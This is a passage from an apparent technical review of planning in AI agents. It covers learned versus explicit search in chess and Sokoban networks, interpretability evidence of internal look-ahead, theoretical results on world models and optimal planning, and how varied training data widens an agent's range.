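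Choosing candidates with the agent's learned value function gave a success rate 1.66 points lower than choosing at random. A selector that used the actual outcomes gained only 1.40 points over random choice, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 3.40 when the researchers resampled whole episodes. A perfect world model might therefore have added little unless the agent also proposed better candidates. The estimate is rough because each candidate had only two trials, and it covers one agent in one simulator.

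Liu and colleagues also found a bug that silently scrambled the simulator's camera images. It was rare when the robot acted directly from its policy but much more common when the robot planned, so such a bug could make planning look less useful than it is if no one noticed it.

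## Agents that plan well without explicit search

Some agents, such as DreamerV3's actor, run no search when they act and still choose moves that bring rewards many steps later. Their success may come from an earlier search whose results were stored in the weights, or from something like a search inside the network. It can't come from a planner using a model at the moment they act.

### Searching now or storing the answer

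The puzzle with the 3-litre and 5-litre jugs has only 16 reachable states, so a programmer could run the search from each of them and store the best first move towards 4 litres in a table. An agent with this table can then choose each move with one lookup, without using the search or the model.

If the goal changes to 1 litre, the table becomes useless. An agent that follows it fills the large jug first, then gets amounts of 3, 2 and 4 litres, but never 1. The search needs only a new goal test to find a plan of four moves: fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and top up the large one, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug. The table also fails if the large jug no longer fits under the tap, because its first move is then impossible. A search with that action deleted from its model still reaches 4 litres in eight moves.

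Chess has far too many positions to store in a table, so a network has to generalise from positions in its training data to new ones. Its play depends on how well that data prepared it. Search depends less on training data because it works from the current position, although it still depends on it somewhat if it uses a learned value function.

### Chess from stored evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can store. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves from about 530 million positions.

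The largest network in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", a transformer with 270 million parameters, takes a position and a move and predicts the player's chance of winning. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. It gets the list of legal moves from ordinary chess software but never computes the position a move would produce.

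The researchers compared it with other programs, some of them with their search switched off:

| Program in 2024 | Search in play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1777 | 56.1% | 5 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 ms |
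| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the transformer can't have memorised most of the answers. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, humans resign lost games while programs play on, and programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

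The agent finished 412 rating points behind the engine that had labelled its data. Under the standard rating formula, it would be expected to score about 9% against that engine.

Two of its failures come from evaluating each position in isolation. The network doesn't receive the earlier positions of the game, so it can't detect when a move would cause a draw by repetition. In a winning position, many moves get almost the same top score, so the program may begin one winning plan, switch to another, and fail to win. The researchers partly fixed the first problem with a rule that checks the next move for repetition. For the second, they used Stockfish to choose the move when the network gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this. The program that played on Lichess therefore used some search.

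The mix of training positions also mattered. Ruoss and colleagues normally removed duplicate positions. A smaller network trained this way scored 83.3% on puzzles, but only 49.9% when they trained it on positions in proportion to how often they occur in real games, where the same openings recur constantly.

Storing the results of search in a network can also take a lot of computation. The engine that labelled the transformer's training data used about 24 years of single-processor time. The transformer saves about 1.5 seconds per move compared with that engine, so it would have to play some 520 million moves to save as much time as the labelling took, even ignoring the time spent training the network. Leela with 400 simulations took only twice as long per move as the transformer and was rated 559 points higher. The programs differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a fast network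 with a modest search can evidently compete with a large network that doesn't search.

In one of the paper's smaller experiments, a variant of the program used the exact rules to compute the position after each legal move, then had a network judge that position. When both versions trained on the same number of examples, their ratings differed by 12 points, which is within the margin of error. An exact model of one step ahead therefore gave no measurable advantage over a network that had to learn the effect of each move.

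But Stockfish produced every label by searching with the exact rules of chess. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a network can store much of what a planner finds, but only weak evidence that an agent can do without planning altogether. The same applies to Leela's policy network, which learned to imitate the results of a tree search.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

A cleaner test needs an agent that never used search, even in training. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained such an agent by trial and error on Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. It has no separate world model or built-in planning algorithm.

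After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate future steps with an explicit model. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers gave it extra time by forcing it to stand still for a few steps at the start.

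The full network depended less on past levels than a smaller one that did about a third of the computation. When trained on only 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the full network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, while the smaller network did 33.5 points worse.

Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels, but it took much longer. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in 10 hours.

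All this evidence is behavioural, and a large enough collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* therefore looked for plans inside a network of this type, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, the probes could tell whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The plans read by the probes became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

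The researchers then rewrote the agent's plans in levels that had a short route and a long one, which the agent would normally solve by the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's internal state at each square of the short route, and a direction pattern where the long route began. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the final layer, interventions on the player's own route succeeded in 98.8% of levels and those on a box's route in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns of similar size. In the first layer, interventions on a box's route had a smaller effect, succeeding in 56.2% of levels compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

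Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found where such a network stores its plan. Some of its internal channels are grids with one number for each square. A high number in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had carried over from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute them from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

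The network builds a plan by extending paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a path runs into a wall, the network puts a negative number, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps so that another route can replace it. If two routes are open to the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. This process, which nobody programmed, has much the same effect as a hand-written search.

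### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network without its tree search. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. Each puzzle's best line has at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about that third move before choosing the first.

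In their main method, activation patching, the researchers run the network on two almost identical positions. The second might have an extra pawn that spoils the winning idea. They copy the internal numbers for one square from the spoiled position into the run on the original position. If the network then gives the right move a lower probability, those numbers mattered to its choice. They also blocked particular flows of information between squares. The table gives each effect for a correct move that starts with a probability of 50%.

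| What the researchers changed | Effect on the correct move | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for the square where the third move lands | Falls to 13% on average | Falls to 37% for the most important of the other squares |
| One link that carries information from that square to the first move's square | Falls to 18% or lower in over 10% of puzzles | Much smaller effect from cutting the 4,095 other links in the same component |
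| Information about what the third move would lead to | Falls to 18% or lower in 60% of puzzles | Little effect from the same cut at a random square |

The second result is remarkable because the researchers changed only one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind. A probe also identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

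Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that favour look-ahead and studied one line of play at a time, so they didn't show that the network compares alternative lines, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

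Looking ahead correctly doesn't guarantee the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of the same network would choose, and collected 8,648 puzzles where an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was working. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favour safe play.

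To test whether this preference caused the failures, the researchers shifted the internal numbers of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct solution in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so it also helps beyond the selected cases.

Leela's tree search also finds these moves if it runs for long enough. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value estimates rate the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. In those puzzles, the network's prediction was right but its policy did not follow it, which counts against the attribution claim even within a single network.

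### Search by a program and search in text

Transformers can also search by writing out the steps. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter network trained on text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, the network can write out the new position, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each. It therefore serves as world model, value function and policy at once.

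The researchers used the network for both external and internal search. In external search, a separate MCTS program builds the tree and uses the network to generate each new position and its values. In internal search, the network writes out a small tree of positions and evaluations as text before giving its move.

| | External search | Internal search |
|---|---|---|
| What runs the search | A separate program | The network |
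| Calls to the network per move | Many | One |
| Extra training | None | Written-out trees up to three levels deep, with engine evaluations |
| Replacing only the world model | Possible, with a game engine | Not possible |

Both methods made the network play substantially better. With external search, it reached grandmaster level in chess while considering far fewer positions than a conventional engine, and its play with internal search improved steadily as the researchers allowed larger trees. The gains are good evidence that search still helps a network already trained on a great many engine evaluations.

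External search keeps some advantages of separate parts. If the network returns badly formatted text, the program gives that branch the worst possible value and avoids it. A well-formed but wrong position would pass this check, but a game engine could prevent the error by replacing the network's predictions. Internal search doesn't allow these interventions, because the network generates the next position, its value and the decision to explore it in one stream of text.

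Unlike MuZero's developers, Schultz and colleagues used one network for all four games, with the game identified in a line at the top of the input. The argument from reuse doesn't apply to this system because both the model and the search stay the same across games.

### Do language-model agents plan internally?

Schultz and colleagues trained their network only on game records. General language models have a much broader reach, and recent ones rivalled classical planners on written planning tasks. Many of them reason in text before they answer. Sandmann and colleagues describe an account in which this reasoning is itself a search, with the model as a policy that proposes steps and the chains of reasoning as the paths it explores. On this account, reinforcement learning then updates the model's weights to favour the successful chains, in a loop that resembles MuZero's training.

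It is harder to say whether these models also plan within the network before they write anything. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that it is unresolved whether they internally optimise a goal. Sokoban and chess are unusually easy to study because each square has its own place in the network, so researchers know roughly where to look for a plan. They have no similar guide when an agent is repairing software.

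Sandmann and colleagues point to a partial parallel in language models, where other researchers have found correct answers in the middle layers that later layers overrode, for instance when the prompt included false examples. This shows that a model can compute an answer and then not give it, but not that the model got the answer by considering future actions.

### A model without a separate part

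A network like the Sokoban agent has no separate world model, because the same weights also handle the policy and the search. The claim that the world model sets the planner's reach therefore doesn't refer to a distinct part of the network. The tests on DINO-WM, which improved only the predictor, have no direct equivalent here.

A defender of the claim can reply that the network still contains a model, which researchers can recover. The Sokoban work supports this. Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that mark the square each push would lead to, along with negative signals for impossible moves, and they describe these as parts of a learned transition model. There is also a theorem that, under certain conditions, a model can be recovered from an agent's policy alone. On this view, a network without explicit search has a wide reach because its hidden model is good.

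The reply shows that an agent without a separate model can still have a model. It doesn't show that this hidden model accounts for the agent's reach, because the weights that predict where a box will go also extend the plan and allow backtracking. The numbers these weights pass along also act partly as a value function, though an odd one. The agent lost reward for every step in training, but the numbers don't represent a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects box and target first.

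Taufeeque and colleagues got the network, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying its path-extending weights by 1.4. The original weights already predicted each single step. The larger ones kept long paths from fading before they were complete, so the change resembles a longer planning horizon more than a better model.

The chess experiments come closer to separating the parts. Jenner and colleagues blocked information about the consequences of the third move. This damaged the network's predictions but left most of the rest intact, and the correct move often lost most of its probability. The blocked components probably have other uses, so the experiment didn't perfectly isolate the predictions. Sandmann and colleagues did nearly the reverse. They changed the network's preference for safety late in the computation, after the look-ahead, and this recovered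 most of the lost solutions.

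## What theory says about models, search and reach

Experiments on a network like the Sokoban agent can't fully separate its model from its search, but theorists can do so by assuming that a planner has a perfect model or unlimited computing time and working out what follows.

### Unlimited computation

If computation cost nothing, the model and the objective would settle what a planner could do. Take a domain with a finite number of states and actions, and a task that lasts m steps. Let V_k(s) be the highest expected reward that the planner can collect from state s with k steps left. Then

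V_k(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + Σ_s' p(s' | s, a)·V_(k−1)(s') ], with V_0(s) = 0

The planner computes V_1 for every state, then V_2, up to V_m. At each step it takes the action with the highest computed value. It considers every action in every state, so it can't overlook a better plan. It derives its value function from the model and needs no policy prior. The same few lines of code therefore plan optimally in every finite domain, provided the model is exact.

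AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends this idea to environments that the agent doesn't know in advance. Its world model is a mixture of all the programs that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI discards programs that contradict its experience and plans exhaustively with the rest, up to a fixed horizon. The search never changes, and the model covers every environment that a computer could simulate, so AIXI is the strongest candidate for an agent whose model gives it universal reach.

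No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will ever produce a given output. The computation needed for exhaustive planning also grows exponentially with the horizon. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter described a problem that would remain even if AIXI could be run. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the choice of language sets the initial weights. With a bad choice, AIXI starts with a probability close to 1 of losing all future reward if it departs from some routine. It then keeps to the routine and never collects the data that would correct this estimate. Even a universal model with unlimited search can therefore fail because it lacks the right experience.

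In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. Its model mixes simple predictors instead of all programs, and each predictor guesses the next bit of input from the most recent bits. Context tree weighting averages over a huge number of these predictors efficiently. The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search instead of searching exhaustively, and it uses random play inside the model to estimate what comes after the last node.

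The researchers tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a puzzle in which it must listen to work out which of two doors hides a tiger. It began each task without the rules and came close to optimal play in these small tasks. In a version of Pac-Man with a limited view, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

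This is a cleaner case of reuse than MuZero, because the agent had no trained value function or policy prior that could change along with the model. The researchers still chose the planning horizon and the number of past bits for each domain, and all the domains except Pac-Man are tiny.

### A perfect model that doesn't help enough

A hypothetical lock opens after the right sequence of 20 moves, each a push, a pull, a left turn or a right turn. A planner has an exact simulator of this lock. It can test whether any complete sequence would open the lock, but it can't read the simulator's code. There are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences, so trying them all at a million a second takes 12.7 days. With 30 moves, it would take more than 36,000 years.

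Now suppose the lock clicks after each correct move, and the simulator predicts the click. The planner tries up to four moves at each step and keeps the one that clicks, so it needs at most 80 tries.

A planner could use the click in several ways. A more detailed model could predict it, the objective could reward each correct move, or a value function could rate unfinished sequences. Only the first improves the model, which already predicted correctly which sequences open the lock. DreamerV3's developers took the second approach when they rewarded each of the 12 items on the way to a diamond. Planning programs that can read their model compute a similar signal from the domain file.

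No automatic method can always find such a signal quickly, unless computer scientists are badly wrong about what is hard to compute. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be quickly translated into a planning task, so a planner that was fast on all tasks could be used to solve every problem in the class quickly. Bylander's result holds even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

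Planning is difficult partly because a short domain description can require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules fit in a few lines, but 64 discs take 2^64 − 1 moves. A computer that wrote down a billion moves a second would need about 585 years to finish.

But Bylander's theorem concerns the worst case. FF and its successors solve large tasks in many domains because those domains have structure that their heuristics can use. The theorem therefore rules out a single planner that is fast on every exact model, but it doesn't show how many useful domains are hard.

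The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, are easier to misapply. They concern search methods that learn about a problem only by trying candidates. If every way of assigning scores to the candidates is equally likely, all methods that never repeat a candidate do equally well on average. For example, if each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, there are eight possible arrangements, and whichever box a searcher opens first contains a prize in four of them. The contents of that box give no information about the other two, so no order of opening them is better than another. The lock without clicks is a similar case if all codes are equally likely.

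The theorems don't rule out a planner that is good in many real domains. Nearly all possible assignments of scores are patternless tables, far too long to write down or learn as a model, while real domains have regularities. The theorems also don't cover planners that analyse a readable model, as FF does when it ignores delete lists. They do imply that a search that works well in many domains must suit something those domains have in common, so part of its reach comes from its built-in assumptions.

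### Models that are right only for some purposes

Exhaustive planners need a model that is right about everything, but a learned model can be useful without that. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what it has to get right. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state. Looking one step ahead with a model gives

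(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ·v(s') ]

where the policy chooses a, and the model supplies the reward and the next state s'. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if it gives the correct result for every combination of the two.

Suppose a robot stands in a hallway. The left door leads to a workshop and the right door to a kitchen, and each room has a charger worth 5 points. A faulty model predicts that both doors lead to the workshop.

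| Task | Real value of left and right door | Value in the faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Fetch a cup from the kitchen, worth 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 0 |

The faulty model is as good as a perfect one for recharging but useless for fetching the cup. A better search wouldn't help with the cup, because nothing in the model distinguishes the two doors.

A change of policy can expose a fault in the same way. Suppose the robot has always crossed a river by the bridge, a route worth 6, and its model is exact for every policy that uses the bridge. But the model has always valued the ferry at 3, when its real value is 8. A planner that uses this model will keep choosing the bridge. More generally, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a model gives every deterministic policy its correct value, planning with it yields an optimal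 policy, even if its predictions about irrelevant details, such as the background of an image, are arbitrary. The guarantee is lost if the model can be wrong about one policy, because that one may be the only optimal policy. The measured failures of MuZero's model on actions that the agent seldom took fit this pattern.

Fewer models qualify as the requirements on them increase. In a domain with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, specifying the transition probabilities takes 360 numbers. If the policies are varied enough to reveal the effect of every action, then by a bound in the 2020 paper, a model that is correct for five independent functions has at most 200 numbers left free, and only the true model is correct for ten.

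A "better model" can mean one that predicts more accurately or one that is more useful for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a network is too small to represent the environment exactly, the version that best fits the recorded transitions may give wrong values, while another version of the same size, which predicts the next state less accurately, would give the right ones and so be better for planning. Whether a model is good enough depends on the objective and on the policies that the search will consider, so the reach of such a planner can't be determined from its model alone.

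Training on several goals can remove some of this ambiguity. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one goal, where the best achievable value of a square d steps from the goal is γ^d. These values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of two equally distant squares the move leads to. A second goal usually lies at different distances from the two squares, so its values distinguish them.

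Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals are enough to determine the model from an agent's exact value functions. In a finite, deterministic environment, one goal can be enough if its rewards give every state a different value. If the environment is random, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. Fewer goals were enough in their experiments. In three versions of a four-room maze, with increasing randomness, they recovered an almost perfect model from agents trained on 1, 4 and 20 goals.

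### General agents contain world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask the reverse question, whether an agent that succeeds at many goals must have learned a model. They define an agent as any rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action, so it need not have a separate model or a search.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal may also include two sequences, where completing either counts as success.

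The agent doesn't have to be optimal. For every goal of depth up to n, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ)·P(success of the best possible agent)

The number δ limits the agent's regret, or how far it falls short of the best agent. With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out each transition probability P from its choices, with an error of at most

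√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

| True probability P | Depth n | δ | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The agent in the third row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but its policy still contains a fairly accurate model if it achieves that rate on very long goals. In the last row, the permitted error is almost five times the probability, so an agent can satisfy the condition even if it has almost no information about rare events.

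The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds with probability 0.7, and someone wants to recover this number from the robot's policy. The robot has to try the grip 10 times, returning to the same starting position between tries. Its first action commits it to predicting either at most r successes or more than r, and the better choice depends on r.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better bet |
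|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

An optimal robot switches bets at r = 7. This happens only if its grip has a success rate between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the switch reveals the rate to within that range. With 100 tries, the range narrows to between 0.69 and 0.70. A suboptimal robot gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.4, it may choose wrongly at r = 7, where the worse bet is still more than 60% as likely to win as the better one, but it must choose correctly in every other row. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state yields the whole model.

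Short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent whose goals all concern only the next state can be optimal by knowing which action is most likely to succeed. It picks the same action whether two actions' chances of success are 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow down the transition probabilities at all from such an agent's policy.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. But the recovered models were accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

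The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports part of the claim that the world model sets a planner's reach. If an environment is too complex for an agent to learn how it works, the agent can't be reliably competent there at goals that take many steps, whatever its architecture. A poor model therefore limits what an agent can do. But the theorem establishes only that the agent's policy contains information about how the environment works. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

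The agent is also "general" only in the sense that it handles many goals in one environment with fixed rules. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that adapting to enough changes in the environment requires a causal model, which is more demanding. If a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading always change together, the transition probabilities may not reveal which causes the other. An agent could achieve every goal in that room without knowing which, then go wrong when someone warms the thermometer by hand. Competence at many tasks in one domain is therefore weaker evidence about reach across domains.

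### How far the theorem extends

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents can't meet the condition. For any imperfect agent whose current state and goal fully determine its action, and any δ below 1, some goal is deep enough that the agent falls short of the required success rate. For example, if an agent completes each sub-goal 99% as often as the best agent does, it completes a chain of 100 only 37% as often, and a chain of 500 less than 1% as often. The original theorem still holds at any fixed depth, but such an agent can't keep the same δ as goals get deeper.

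Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using only goals whose best success rate depends on that transition. If an agent does well on these goals, its implied estimate is accurate to within

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ·P(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.02. An agent can then have an accurate model of logging in to a website and a poor model of the rest of the site. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so researchers can use it to check an agent in a known environment but not to learn how an unknown one works.

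*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the condition in another way, by requiring low regret only on average over the bets and allowing the agent to randomize its actions. The average error of the recovered model then has two terms, one that shrinks as 1/√n and one proportional to the average regret. The averaged condition is closer to how researchers measure real agents, and it fits the experiment in which agents failed at some goals and still yielded good models.

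Two recent results seem to conflict about what can be recovered when part of the state is hidden, but they use different kinds of goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the model can still be recovered if δ is below 1/2. Nayebi states that low regret alone doesn't reveal the hidden dynamics, because different dynamics can produce the same observations. Cifuentes defines success by the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Nayebi's tests concern what the agent will observe, so the agent must remember differences in its history that affect future observations, but it doesn't have to know the hidden dynamics that produce those observations. Nayebi's version seems closer to what a real agent could learn from experience.

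Cifuentes also points out that the proof's goals require little planning. After the first action, which places the bet, an agent can achieve the best possible success rate by moving at random, because it has unlimited time to return to the starting position. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

If the lock resets after every wrong sequence, an agent that moves at random is certain to open it eventually. That agent counts as optimal for the goal "eventually open the lock", even though it may need trillions of attempts. The theorem's standard of competence therefore leaves out search effort, which is what keeps a planner with a perfect model of the lock from opening it.

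*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a similar theorem for models that cover only the actions an agent can usefully take in each situation, and argues that such partial models can speed up search exponentially. If only 5 of 30 actions are worth considering at each step, there are about 60 million times fewer possible 10-step plans. A broader model can therefore make planning harder, unless something else in the planner narrows the choice of actions.

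### From a model back to competence

Richens and colleagues prove that broad competence requires a world model. Their theorem doesn't establish the converse, that a broad model is sufficient for broad competence. They do argue that an accurate model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further data. This is correct for a planner with unlimited computation, but when computation is limited, whether the planner finds good policies depends on the search and its guidance, as in the lock example.

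Letcher and colleagues provide some direct evidence on this converse. They trained an agent to move a simulated two-joint arm to just four goal positions, then extracted the world model implicit in its value functions. Entirely inside that model, they trained new policies for goals of a different kind, such as turning the joints at a given speed, and these policies were nearly optimal. The agent's value functions already contained the information needed for the new goals, but using it took a new objective and more training, and the arm is simple enough that this training succeeded.

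## Training data as the source of a learned model's range

Theorems can assume a model of a given accuracy, but a learning system has to build its model from recorded experience. MuZero's training procedure produced a Go model from games of Go and a Pong model from games of Pong. One can therefore argue that the training procedure is the general part of MuZero, and that the data determine what each trained planner can do.

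This argument attributes the planner's reach to the training data rather than the world model, contrary to the attribution claim. The contributions of the data and the model are hard to separate because the same data also train the value function and the policy prior.

### The range of a procedure and the range of a trained system

Let D_e be the data from environment e, and let A(D_e) be the system that learning procedure A produces from that data. Its score in environment e′ is J(A(D_e), e′). These scores form a table with a row for each trained system and a column for each test environment. The diagonal, where e′ = e, shows how widely the procedure works, while each row shows how widely one trained system works.

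MuZero's developers trained a separate model for each of 60 games and tested each model only on its own game. In Zhu's formal account, the aim is a high average reward over many environments, which has to be measured by testing the same model in all of them.

*Flying on Imagination* fills in a whole table for a flying robot that has to reach a target without hitting anything. Its developers trained DreamerV3-style agents in a simulated room of 16 × 7 × 7 metres with five obstacles, and varied only how the obstacles were placed:

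- in one fixed layout;
- in one of five fixed layouts, including the first;
- in new positions every time, spread evenly over the room;
- in new positions every time, each drawn independently, so that obstacles could cluster.

Each agent's world model first learned from recordings of simple exploratory flights in its own setting. The agent then practised there for a million steps, which trained its policy and adjusted its model. The developers tested every agent in every setting, and also in a room with ten obstacles. These are the success rates over 200 flights:

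| Training layouts | Fixed | Five | Even | Independent | Ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | **99.5%** | 89.5% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 54.5% |
| Five | 88.0% | **88.5%** | 87.5% | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Even | 97.0% | 96.5% | **92.5%** | 89.5% | 72.0% |
| Independent | 91.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | **88.0%** | 67.0% |

The agent with the narrowest training has the best score on the diagonal and the worst results in the last three columns. Testing each agent only in its own setting would have ranked it first. The difference also appeared on a real robot. All four agents flew through a corridor that resembled the simulation. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects, the fixed-layout agent failed all three attempts, while the other three agents succeeded every time.

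These results strongly suggest that varied data widen a system's range, although each row comes from one trained policy. The model's part in this is less clear. Before the agents practised, the developers measured how well each model predicted depth images once it stopped receiving real observations. In the setting with independent placement, the mean squared error was 3.07 for the fixed-layout model and 3.56 for the five-layout model. Despite its less accurate model, the five-layout agent later succeeded in 90% of flights there, compared with 75% for the fixed-layout agent. Practice changed the models after the measurement, so the comparison isn't decisive, but the five layouts may have helped mainly by training a more careful policy.

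### The same data with a different model design

Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, varied both the data and the design of the model. They trained DreamerV3 agents to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated two-legged body walk. For each task, one agent trained with a single standard setting, while others trained with 100 settings drawn from a range, such as different pole lengths or joint strengths.

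The agents with varied training differed in how they received the setting's value c. One never received it. For another, the researchers added c to the observations. DreamerV3 has no observations while it imagines, so this model has to carry c in its internal state. In the researchers' own design, c enters every step of the memory update,

h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1), c)

and the actor and critic receive it too. A score of 1 matches an expert agent that trained in roughly the test setting, and 0 matches random actions:

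| Agent | Pole length, from images: inside range | Outside range | Joint strength, from state data: inside range | Outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 100 settings, c hidden | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 100 settings, c in the observation | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 100 settings, c in every part | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Varied data made the agents close to expert inside the range but left a large gap outside it. The last three rows use the same range of settings, so the data alone can't explain why the pole-balancing score outside the range rose from 0.17 to 0.37. But the new design didn't always help. When gravity and joint strength both varied, the walker with the new design scored 0.68 outside the range, while the one that never received their values scored 0.76.

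The form of the input mattered even more. When the cart-pole agent received numerical state data instead of images, it scored 0.995 outside the range after training with only a single pole length. Presumably, similar corrections balance short and long poles, and the difficulty is in interpreting unfamiliar images.

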